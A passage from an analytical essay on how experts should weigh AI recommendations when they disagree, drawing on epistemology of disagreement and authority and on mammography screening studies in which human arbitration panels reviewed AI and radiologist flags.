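Taken literally, though, "only if" is too strong. Nobody can verify on the day of the application that a borrower will repay, but the loan evaluators still benefited from seeing the algorithm's reasons. They could check whether the reasons supported the recommendation. Similarly, if a network's explanation for "pneumonia" highlights the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, the radiologist learns that this network has provided no evidence of pneumonia, though the patient may still have it. An explanation can discredit an algorithm's answer without showing the right one, and the person then has to rely on other evidence.

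Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators made much better decisions when they had both the algorithm's explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. This fits the idea that people need other evidence to check an explanation against.

People may also misuse an explanation by treating their failure to understand it as evidence that the answer is wrong. In interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow a system's rationale. Doing so is sensible if the rationale contradicts itself, but less so if the algorithm has found a real pattern that doctors haven't learned yet.

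### Showing or hiding the algorithm's doubts

An algorithm could instead give a confidence score with each answer. If the scores are calibrated, answers scored at 60% will be wrong 40% of the time, so they are a good place to look for errors. But on a yes-or-no question, a person gains by taking over those cases only if she is right more than 60% of the time, and they are often hard for her too. Confidence scores also won't reveal mistakes the algorithm makes with high confidence, such as KataGo's.

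A more drastic option is to hide the predictions that are most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with clinicians who diagnosed and treated hospital patients. The method assumes that people who are told a prediction has been hidden will decide as they would without AI. Clinicians' accuracy fell from 66% without AI to 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions, and hiding those predictions brought it back to 64%. But the clinicians then made different mistakes, missing more diagnoses and treatments than they did without AI, perhaps because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

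Training might help people learn where an algorithm fails. *Do as AI say* suggests letting doctors practise on selected cases that show its strengths and weaknesses, though how best to do this is still an open question. Unlike a general warning, practice could raise *w* without raising *r*. Doctors may also need to monitor their own thinking. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), 80 physicians received a mixture of correct and incorrect AI advice, and many of their wrong diagnoses arose because they failed to monitor their reasoning about it.

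### The average result, and why better algorithms make it harder

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Vinas and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone, which is the opposite of its average result.

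Adding the AI tended to improve on people's results when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing. Whether the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence made no clear difference on average. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the systems in them are far weaker than current ones. If the pattern holds, adding people to stronger systems would make the results worse for more decisions.

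*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a large language model. The physicians with access had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have rejected good answers from the model, or they may never have asked the questions that would have produced them.

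Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that this problem is built into any algorithm that outperforms doctors. An algorithm can do better than a doctor only in cases where the two disagree. Doctors find its advice hardest to accept in those same cases, because they don't know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe. The advice therefore has to be accurate and also change the doctor's mind when the doctor is wrong.

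For yes-or-no answers, the first step of the argument follows from the earlier analysis of complementarity, in which an algorithm changes decisions only when it disagrees with the physician. An algorithm that agrees can still help, for example by saving time or, if both give probabilities, by strengthening the physician's suspicion.

This problem is hard to fix because anything that makes an algorithm more persuasive when the physician is wrong may also make it more persuasive when the physician is right, as happened with the highlighted X-rays. Marwaha and colleagues suggest structured procedures for handling disagreements, but these would have to make physicians better at judging when to follow the algorithm, not just more likely to follow it.

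As algorithms improve, people also have to be much more selective about which answers they overturn if they are to improve the results. The second readers of mammograms were about nine times as likely to overturn a wrong first reading as a right one, which helped substantially when the first readers were right 75% of the time. With the same ratio, they would add almost nothing if the first reader were right 90% of the time, and they would make the results worse if it were right 95% of the time. To keep helping, they would have to become more selective as obvious mistakes, like the harmless calcium deposits, became rarer.

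## Should an expert treat the algorithm as an equal, an authority or an instrument?

Experts who are told to override an algorithm more selectively still need to know how much to trust it when it disagrees with them. Philosophers have asked the same question about disagreements between people.

### Two copy-editors

Epistemic peers are people who are equally well placed to get a question right. *More Hope for Conciliationism* describes two equally good copy-editors who mark the same article under a strict style guide. One finds 76 mistakes and the other finds 70. Both are rested, and each gets the same total as before on a recount. At least one is wrong, but neither has a reason to think it is the other.

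On the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen defended in 2007, each editor should give the other's count as much weight as her own, and so become much less confident. Elga argues that giving her own count more weight would have absurd results. If the first editor decides that she is 70% likely to be right whenever she and Rory disagree, then after 100 disagreements she will expect to have been right in about 70. She will be almost certain that she is the better editor, even though nobody has checked any of the articles.

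The equal-weight view also rules out circular reasoning. The first editor can't say "There are 76 mistakes, so Rory missed six", because the number of mistakes is what they disagree about.

Defenders of "steadfast" views reply that a person can sometimes keep her original opinion. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that the evidence about the question itself is what matters. If the article has 76 mistakes and the first editor found them by careful work, Rory's slip doesn't make that work worse. This may be true, but it helps only an editor who already knows which of them slipped.

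Kelly also objects to the ban on circular reasoning. In Justin's version of Kelly's example, Rory's colleague Max, who usually knows as much history as she does, announces that the Black Death never happened. Kelly's point is that Rory can surely dismiss this because the Black Death did happen. Christensen answers that she has other grounds for dismissing it, since Max is much more likely to be joking, or to have lost a bet, than to have honestly weighed the evidence and reached that conclusion. A pharmacist can reason the same way when software calculates a dose 1,000 times the usual one, because a wrong unit is a more likely explanation than a discovery about the drug.

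### When is an algorithm a peer?

The answer depends on how we define a peer. Elga defines peers as parties who are equally likely to be right. Kelly requires them to be equal in such things as evidence, intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, point out that some of these qualities hardly apply to AI systems. Elga's definition is easier to use, because a hospital can measure how often an algorithm is right.

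If an expert and an algorithm are right equally often on a yes-or-no question, each is right in half of their disagreements. But if the question is whether a patient has a rare disease, a patient they disagree about is still probably healthy. Averaging their probability estimates is a mistake if each has separate evidence. The copy-editors are a special case because they read the same text.

The copy-editors can also go through the disputed mistakes together, one by one. An expert can't do this with an algorithm that produces only a score. Grote and Berens (2020) discuss a dermatologist and a skin-cancer program that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Grote and Berens think it is hard for the dermatologist to decide how much weight to give the program without knowing how it reaches its answers.

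She could learn much of what she needs from the program's record, though. If it was right in 60% of similar disagreements, then 60% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that it is right this time, even if she doesn't know how it works. Knowing its reasons would help her judge whether this case is an exception. With a human colleague, she can usually ask for reasons but doesn't know how often the colleague is wrong.

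Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares deferring to an opaque AI with deferring to a specialist. Patients reasonably trust specialists whose reasoning they could not follow, so a system's opacity doesn't make it unreasonable to trust it. But patients can trust a doctor's reasoning partly because other specialists can follow it and object if it is bad. If nobody can follow a network's reasoning, trust in the network has to rest almost entirely on testing.

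### Replacing one's own reasons

An epistemic authority is someone in a much better position to know the answer. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) says that a person who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, argues that an authority's verdict should replace our own reasons for or against a conclusion. On this view, called preemptionism, a patient who has read about her symptoms and then hears a good doctor's diagnosis should adopt the diagnosis and stop counting what she read as evidence either way.

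The main argument for treating the algorithm as an authority is its track record. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor is right in 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 34% of cases. If the doctor always adopts the algorithm's answer, she is right 90% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a fifth of the disagreements, chosen at random, she is right 86% of the time. Keeping her own answer in any share of the disagreements makes her less accurate than always deferring, if she chooses them no better than at random.

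Preemptionism doesn't require people to believe an authority who says something obviously absurd. In one of Zagzebski's examples, a previously sensible doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, and the patient should stop treating her as an authority. Thomas Grundmann, another preemptionist, suggests warning signs that a layperson can recognise: other authorities disagree, the authority has made a logical mistake, or the claim implies something false in another field.

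Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that three standard objections to preemptionism are even stronger when the authority is an AI system:

- An authority may not have considered something that the other person knows. An AI system's good record can lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- People who have learned to trust a bad authority may be unable to discover their mistake if they set aside all their own reasons. Lange thinks this is worse with AI, because it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as an unreliable person might.
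- People give up their own reasons and may get none in return. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis can't say what supports it, except that the system produced it.

The second objection depends on how easily people notice an AI's failures, and the evidence is mixed. KataGo still predicted a win while it was losing, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, which showed that it was guessing. People also often lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The third objection is weaker if the doctor only wants the correct diagnosis, since she can defer to the algorithm and still record her own reasoning. It matters more if she has to explain the diagnosis to the patient.

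### Does the argument survive private information?

The first objection is the most serious for experts. The track-record calculation assumed that the doctor couldn't tell when she was more likely to be right than the algorithm, but private information can help her tell.

An observer who overrides the table only when she knows that Professor Glotz has a broken leg does better than the table, but she can lose that gain if she also overrides it on hunches. The same can be true of a doctor who knows which patients take blood thinners when the algorithm doesn't have that information.

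The track-record argument therefore counts against the doctor's hunches but not against her overrides for blood thinners. It supports following whichever policy has the best record, and that could be "follow the algorithm unless the patient takes blood thinners" rather than "always follow the algorithm". A preemptionist could reply that the algorithm is not an authority on patients who take blood thinners. That preserves the theory, but the doctor still needs her own knowledge to work out where the algorithm's authority ends.

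Preemptionism also has a problem when the answers are probabilities. If the algorithm gives a bleeding patient a 20% chance of needing an urgent procedure, and the doctor knows the patient takes blood thinners, she should raise the estimate even if she is far less accurate than the algorithm overall.

If her reason is that the patient fainted, and the algorithm already uses fainting as an input, she should not raise the probability again. An expert should therefore follow preemptionism only for evidence that a more accurate algorithm has already used. It isn't always clear which evidence that is. The radiologists who looked for collapsed lungs saw only the X-rays that the programs had analysed, yet they still added information.

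### Lange's four conditions

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which an AI system's output is one more reason to weigh alongside the user's own. He applies it only to systems that have earned the status of authorities. The user should defer to such a system unless at least one of these conditions holds:

1. **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
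2. **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. **A conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. **New evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers to the system, and her own reasons don't affect the answer. That is sensible if the system is more accurate than she is and both have used the same evidence in much the same way.

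Two earlier cases illustrate the first two conditions. Kangaroos were a domain mismatch for Volvo's animal detector, and hotline workers in Allegheny County saw signs of unreliability when risk scores did not fit the families.

The third condition is less helpful because it doesn't determine what the user should believe when two equally accurate systems disagree, only that she should withhold or revisit her deference. If she is about as reliable as the system herself, her own disagreement with it arguably meets the condition every time. The rule then never requires her to defer, and she faces the problem of the two copy-editors again.

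The fourth condition is too easy to meet. A doctor who has spoken to a patient nearly always knows something that the system plausibly did not account for, and clinicians tend to find too many exceptions. A better condition would require a fact that would probably change the system's answer. Lange suggests that the user could give the system the missing information and ask for a new assessment. This may work with a language model, but a nine-item risk score has no field for additional information.

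Lange also expects his view to protect experts' skills, because they must stay alert for exceptions. He offers no data on this, and a doctor who defers in 95 cases out of 100 might get worse at noticing the other five. He thinks few current systems deserve default deference, though some thoroughly tested medical imaging tools come close.

### Deferring, overruling or asking a colleague

Writers on medical ethics have proposed simpler rules, which Pozzi and colleagues sort into three approaches. Bjerring and Busch (2021) hold that a doctor who wants to believe what is most likely to be true should adopt the verdict of a superior AI system. They worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine, since the doctor may be unable to explain the verdict. They allow that her practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the system, but say she must justify departing from it.

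Grote and Berens argue more mildly that deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable because several expert clinicians' opinions have probably gone into training and testing it. This is a good argument if the doctor's mistakes are personal slips, which other experts are unlikely to repeat, but a poor one if the experts share a mistake, because the algorithm will probably have learned it too.

Pozzi and colleagues object that reports of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that deference undervalues doctors' tacit knowledge and what patients tell them. The first objection is a reason to check a system's record, but it doesn't show that doctors should refuse to defer to a system with a good record.

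The overruling approach gives the human the final say, but doesn't give them a reason to think the system is wrong. Many guidelines and some laws require that a person be able to override an AI system, though Pozzi and colleagues complain that these rules rarely explain when to do so. They illustrate the danger with an accident unrelated to medical AI. In 2015, a human overruled a computerised safety system on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people.

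Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", which requires the doctor in charge to get a second opinion from another doctor if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts their own. They justify this by arguing that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and an AI system can't do on equal terms.

Pozzi and colleagues reply that a second opinion takes time, may introduce a third answer, and comes from someone who also has human biases. They also object that the rule treats agreement between the doctor and the system as unproblematic, although both can be wrong. They argue that if we don't know which side is right, we can't justify requiring a second opinion only when the two disagree.

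That last argument is weak. If the doctor and the system give opposite answers about whether a patient has a disease, one of them must be wrong. When they agree, an error is usually much less likely. A hospital with few spare doctors therefore has a good reason to have them review the disagreements, even though this won't catch the mistakes that the doctor and the system both make.

### A small clot in the lung

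Pozzi and colleagues test the three approaches on an invented case. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung, but the clot is small and in a small branch.

In a hypothetical case, an experienced clinician, Dr Parker, and a program called PE-TER disagree about how to treat a patient with a small acute pulmonary embolism. The condition can kill up to 30% of patients if untreated. The standard drugs, anticoagulants, stop clots from growing but can cause serious bleeding, and the evidence is mixed on whether clots this small need them. PE-TER, which performs comparably to doctors, recommends a full dose. Dr Parker would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.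 The patient seems stable and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

If Parker defers, she may ignore the patient's worries and what she has seen at the bedside. If she overrules PE-TER, she may disregard useful information about how similar patients fared. Asking a colleague could delay urgent treatment, and the colleague might recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots.

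Pozzi and colleagues recommend first finding out why Parker and PE-TER differ. They may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or reflect different values. Parker could repeat a test, look for more evidence or adjust the treatment, perhaps by choosing a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. The researchers conclude that no standard procedure can cover every kind of disagreement, and that a disagreement can be useful because it reveals uncertainty.

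Looking for the source of the disagreement helps here. In one passage, Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compares the patient with stable, otherwise healthy people, for whom the full dose worked best. But this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If PE-TER made that comparison, Parker has a strong reason to discount its advice, and this would count as a mismatch or missing evidence under Lange's conditions. If PE-TER already took the bleeding history into account, she can't use that history as a reason to override it. She should find out which is true before doing anything more complicated.

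The short course is harder to justify, because a compromise between two opinions isn't necessarily a good treatment. Suppose that leaving the patient untreated carries a 4% risk of a dangerous clot and a 1% risk of a serious bleed, while the full dose carries a 1% risk of a clot and a 4% risk of a bleed. If the short course carries a 2% risk of each, it is the best choice for someone who considers the two harms equally bad. If it carries a 3% risk of each, at least one of the other two options is better, however bad one thinks a clot is compared with a bleed. Parker should choose the short course only if its risks are acceptable, and PE-TER's recommendation of a full dose is at best indirect evidence of whether they are.

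Parker also can't leave the disagreement open for long, because withholding the drugs while she thinks means she is already following her own plan. She could set a time limit, enter any missing facts into PE-TER, and ask the patient how much they fear a bleed compared with a clot. If she and PE-TER still differ about the risks, she needs to know which has been more accurate for patients like this one.

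The embolism case also concerns treatment more than diagnosis, since Parker and PE-TER agree that the patient has a clot but disagree about what to do. Kempt and Nagel formulated their rule for diagnosis, where there is often a fact to find and more time to find it. The case shows that the rule is a poor fit for urgent treatment decisions, but a second opinion may still be a good way to determine whether a mole is cancerous.

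### Can an algorithm be an authority at all?

Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Lange supports this with a functional definition, under which an authority must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge but doesn't need to have beliefs.

Critics say that authority requires more than reliability. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Accountability gives people a reason to be careful, but we don't need it as evidence of a system's accuracy if we have measured that accuracy directly. Accountability matters more for deciding who should answer to a patient who has been harmed.

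In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that AI systems cannot be genuine experts because they lack the intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But they think a person who successfully makes a system part of their own work can form a "hybrid" agent with it that is both an expert and an authority. Any such hybrid would still need to be tested, because in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

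In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) argue that doctors should treat AI as a tool and not as an authority, as long as a goal of medicine is to know why something is so. They follow Popowicz, who holds in *Doctor Knows Best* that doctors have authority because they know how to use a good method of inquiry. They argue that medicine uses experiments to find causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations in data.

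Alex London points out that doctors often don't know why their treatments work either. For example, they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without fully understanding how it does so. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine keeps trying to fill such gaps, for example with randomised trials. But a trial can show that a drug works without explaining how. A trial can also test the policy of following an algorithm, and if patients do better under that policy, that is causal evidence by medicine's own standards.

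The distinction between correlation and cause matters more for some questions than for others. To tell whether a lump is cancerous, a doctor needs only a sign that reliably goes with cancer, even if it isn't a cause. To decide whether to send an asthmatic with pneumonia home, she needs to know what will happen if she does, and the correlations in the hospital's records led to the wrong answer. Kerasidou and Kerasidou's argument against deferring to AI is therefore stronger for treatment than for diagnosis.

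*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* argues that revising concepts to fit AI does little to answer the important questions. This may be true of the concept of "authority". *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* observes that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority, and a doctor can rely on an algorithm in the same way.

A doctor already treats a blood test as an instrument. She doesn't consider it her equal or expect it to defend its result. She knows roughly how often it is wrong, combines the result with what she found when she examined the patient, and suspects a mislabelled sample if the result makes no sense. If her examination can't add anything to the test, she goes by the test. She can treat an algorithm the same way and still trust it far more than herself on some questions.

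*AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) argues that AI is a new kind of case because it can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Language models make this plausible, because a doctor can ask one for its reasons, which she can't do with a blood test. If the model cites a clinical trial, she can look it up, as she would if a colleague had mentioned it. But she can't judge from a persuasive answer how often the model is right. For that she needs its track record, as she does for a blood test.

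## What happens when a panel of experts settles the disagreement?

Breast screening already has something close to Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Like the German programme, it has two people read each mammogram, which is called double reading. Some centres send a case to further experts only if the two readers disagree, and others do so whenever either reader wants a recall. These experts' decision, called arbitration, is final.

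Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when an algorithm replaces the second of two readers. They started with the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, mostly taken in 2016. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the software could not process, for instance because of breast implants, and 44 with poor records, which left 45,602. The "human arm" used the original two readers' decisions. The "AI arm" kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of Google's mammography software.

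Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that the two arms produced under each centre's own rules. They saw each woman's current and earlier mammograms, the human readers' opinions and, in the AI arm, the regions the software had marked.

The researchers knew what had happened to each woman over the next 39 months, so they could check the panels' decisions to send women home. In that time, 723 women were diagnosed with cancer. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which symptoms reveal between a clear screen and the next one. The other 235 were next-round cancers, which the following screening found about three years later.

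### How the software's advantage disappeared

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Warren and colleagues call the AI arm noninferior because they could rule out that it was more than five percentage points worse on either measure, but they could not show that it found more cancers. As in the earlier British comparison, the long follow-up makes both sensitivities look low.

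Before arbitration, at least one of the two readers in the AI arm flagged 473 of the women with cancer, compared with 403 in the human arm. The panels cut these numbers to 356 and 347. The counts in this table come from the published percentages, and those for women without cancer are approximate.

| Women | Human arm, flagged | Human arm, recalled after arbitration | AI arm, flagged | AI arm, recalled after arbitration |
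|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round cancer (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| No cancer (44,879) | 3,900 | 1,570 | 5,300 | 1,440 |

In the AI arm, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which removed about 3,860 false recalls. It also lowered sensitivity from 32.4% to 8.8% for interval cancers and from 34.0% to 8.1% for next-round cancers. The panels removed 117 correct recalls, including 24 for cancers that the original screening had found. That is one correct recall removed for every 33 false ones, compared with one for every 42 in the human arm.

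In both arms, the panels recalled more than 92% of the women whose cancer the original screening had found. But they recalled flagged women whose cancer appeared later at about the same rate as flagged women who had no cancer (25% and 27% in the AI arm, 41% and 40% in the human arm). Since this also happened when both readers were human, distrust of the software can't be the whole explanation. Many of the later cancers were probably too faint for anyone on the panel to tell from harmless tissue.

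Panels are also inconsistent. At the second centre, a panel had originally reviewed every recall, so all 183 women whose cancers were found there had been recalled with a panel's approval. Given the same two human opinions, the new panels decided against recalling 18 of them. The new panels may have been less cautious because no patient's care depended on their decisions.

### Is 33 to 1 a good trade?

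A ratio of 33 to 1 means that about 2.9% of the women the panels cleared in the AI arm had cancer within 39 months. By the earlier formula for recall thresholds, clearing them was right if a missed cancer is less than 33 times as bad as a needless recall. The example given with that formula used weights of 9 and 19, both well below 33.

Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would also be impractical. It would have brought back 12.7% of the women in the AI arm instead of 3.9%. A Plymouth audit in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) gives the NHS's acceptable limit as under 10% even for first screens, which lead to more recalls than later ones.

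Arbitration was worthwhile, but the panels' skill accounts for less of the benefit than the ratio suggests. Before the panels met, flagged women without cancer already outnumbered those with later cancers by about 43 to 1, so clearing women at random would have missed later cancers at nearly the same rate.

The ratio averaged 33 to 1 but also differed between the two readers. Panels overruled the software on 2,307 women without cancer and 93 with it, or 25 to 1. By subtraction, the ratio was about 65 to 1 for women whom only the first human reader had flagged. A woman whose flag was dismissed was therefore more than twice as likely to have cancer if the software had flagged her. Based on these figures, the panels should have been slower to dismiss the software's flags than the human reader's, unless many of the software's flags were right only by luck.

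The harm from a wrong dismissal depends on what it is compared with. The original screening had missed 80 of the 93 cancers, so the panels left the women with those cancers no worse off than ordinary care had. But those women lost a chance of earlier treatment that the software might have given them.

### Right for the wrong reason

The software draws boxes around the regions it classifies as suspicious, which makes it possible to check whether it flagged a woman because of her cancer. Experts outside the study had recorded the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women.

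| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places | 20 |
| One cancer, but not another that the woman also had | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, the software was right that they had, or would soon have, a detectable cancer, but it marked the wrong place. A panel that saw harmless tissue there and dismissed the mark judged it correctly. Recalling these women might not have helped them. Doctors would probably have concentrated on the marked spot, and a benign biopsy there could have reassured everyone while the cancer grew elsewhere. The extra scans might have revealed the cancer, but nobody can rely on that.

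Ordinary accuracy figures count such a flag as a success. In RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers*, Dr Bahl warns that this can inflate an algorithm's sensitivity. In the London study, the software's sensitivity fell from 27% to 16% for interval cancers, and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers, when only marks in the right place counted.

A flag in the wrong place may still be informative. The software flagged about 7% of the women without cancer, so by chance alone it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers. The published rates imply that it flagged roughly 48 of them with marks only in the wrong place. The software may be responding to some feature of the whole breast that is linked to higher risk, or the experts may have misjudged where some cancers began. If the first explanation is right, such a flag is a reason to examine both breasts more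 thoroughly, perhaps with ultrasound, but not a reason to think the marked spot is cancer.

In each of the other 48 women, the software had correctly marked at least one cancer, but the panel still sent her home. False marks may have been partly to blame. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer, and a reader who has just dismissed two false marks may not look closely at a third mark. The pairs said they were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of these cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm.

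The panels could also use earlier mammograms, which the software does not look at. These were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. Where earlier images were available, the panels said the images changed their decision in 66% of cases among the 93 women (another passage of the paper gives 71%) and in 60% of all arbitrations. A patch that looked the same three years ago is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged.

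That pattern suggests earlier images led the panels to dismiss some real cancers, but it doesn't show that the panels would have done better without those images. More than nine in ten of the arbitrated cases were women without cancer, and the earlier images may have spared many of them a recall, though Warren and colleagues don't report how many. They suggest building earlier images into the software's predictions, which would at least give both sides the same evidence.

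### What the extra arbitrations cost

Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings but gave the panels more to do. The first centre arbitrates only disagreements, and its arbitrations rose 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The second arbitrates every proposed recall, and its arbitrations rose 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125.

The software still saves work unless arbitration is extremely slow. The first centre saved about 18 readings for each extra arbitration, and the second about 40. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, Warren and colleagues estimated that the software saves 36% and 44% of reading time at the two centres. Their counts give about 33% and 34% on the same assumption. Two people would still have to read the 8.7% of mammograms that the software can't handle.

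The difference between the centres shows that readers adapt when they know a panel will review their decisions. Before arbitration, the human arm's specificity was 93.6% at the first centre and 88.8% at the second, where readers knew that colleagues would review every recall. After arbitration, the two were almost equal. The software flagged at a similar rate at both centres, so it caused many more new disagreements at the first, where the human readers were more cautious about recalls.

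Reviewing recalls on which both readers agree may be worthwhile even without an algorithm. Another of the British meeting abstracts describes a unit in Gateshead that started doing this in 2021. Its recall rate for first screens fell from 7.1% to 4.6%, and its cancer detection rate did not fall. But the national target for recalls had just become stricter, so the readers may have changed their habits anyway.

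### Panels in live screening

The London study was retrospective, so panels might decide differently with real patients waiting. The readers knew which opinion was the software's, and only one of the 22 had used such a tool before. Their training consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 example cases. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. With more experience, they might overrule it less often or more selectively.

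Google made the software and employed some of the researchers, although a British public body funded the work. It had also set the software's threshold using 10,000 cases from each centre, as it says it would do before real use. Google's involvement is a reason to want independent replication, especially of the noninferiority result. The company had less to gain from the finding that its software did not lead to earlier detection.

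Human panels also clear women who have cancer when no algorithm is involved. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway, which also uses double reading. The two radiologists disagreed on about 35,800 women. Panels recalled a quarter of them, and 697 of those recalled (8%) had cancer. Of the 30,242 women whom panels cleared, including some whom both radiologists had flagged, 394 (1.3%) were diagnosed with cancer before or at the next screening two years later. The rate in the London human arm was 2.3%, but the follow-up there was longer.

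Garnett's British audit, *Arbitration cancers* (2011), found similar recall figures. Third readers sent 27% of 5,635 disputed cases for assessment, and 8.4% of those women had cancer.

A Swedish trial allows a direct comparison between an algorithm's flags and a radiologist's. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports that two radiologists and an algorithm independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion.

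| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 | 9 |
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 | 19 |
| Two radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 | 9 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 |

The panels recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, but found fewer than half as many cancers among them. The panels seem to have held the AI to a stricter standard, but they could instead have spotted a few fairly clear cancers among its flags and rightly dismissed the rest. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers considered a similar explanation, that the AI's flags may rest on signs less obvious to a radiologist. They planned to follow up the women the panels had cleared. Without those results,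 nobody can say how many cancers the panels missed.

The women whom only radiologists flagged are easier to judge, because so many of them had tests. The panels recalled 623 of them and found 18 cancers, or about 34 needless recalls for each cancer. The London panels turned flagged women away at roughly the same ratio. German radiologists who overrode their software made even more needless recalls, about 94 for each cancer. The 20 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues counted among women whom the software had cleared came from 1,905 recalls.

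*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), another German study, added a program to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women. The program sent 861 extra cases to the consensus conference, which led to 149 extra recalls and the detection of ten extra cancers. The panels recalled about 17% of the women whom only the program had flagged, compared with 5% in Sweden. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, all of a low-risk type, whereas four of the 13 cancers that the program missed were of an aggressive type.

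That study can't show how often the panels were wrong to clear someone, because it counted a woman as cancer-free if the panel recommended no further tests. The combination of two radiologists and the program had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. A randomised trial of 105,934 women avoids this problem by counting interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading. This is good evidence about the whole screening process, but the totals don't show whether the readers or the AI were right when they disagreed.

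A biopsy can sometimes settle the disagreement instead of a panel. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (Han, Yun and colleagues, 2025) covers 194 women at a South Korean clinic who all had a tissue diagnosis. When the radiologist had low suspicion but the AI's score was high, seven of 16 women had cancer. When the radiologist was more suspicious but the score was low, eight of 41 did. But the radiologist had rated every mammogram as at least somewhat suspicious, so the study includes no cases in which the human reader saw nothing, which were the cases where the London panels and the software disagreed most sharply.

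## When should a rule give one side the last word?

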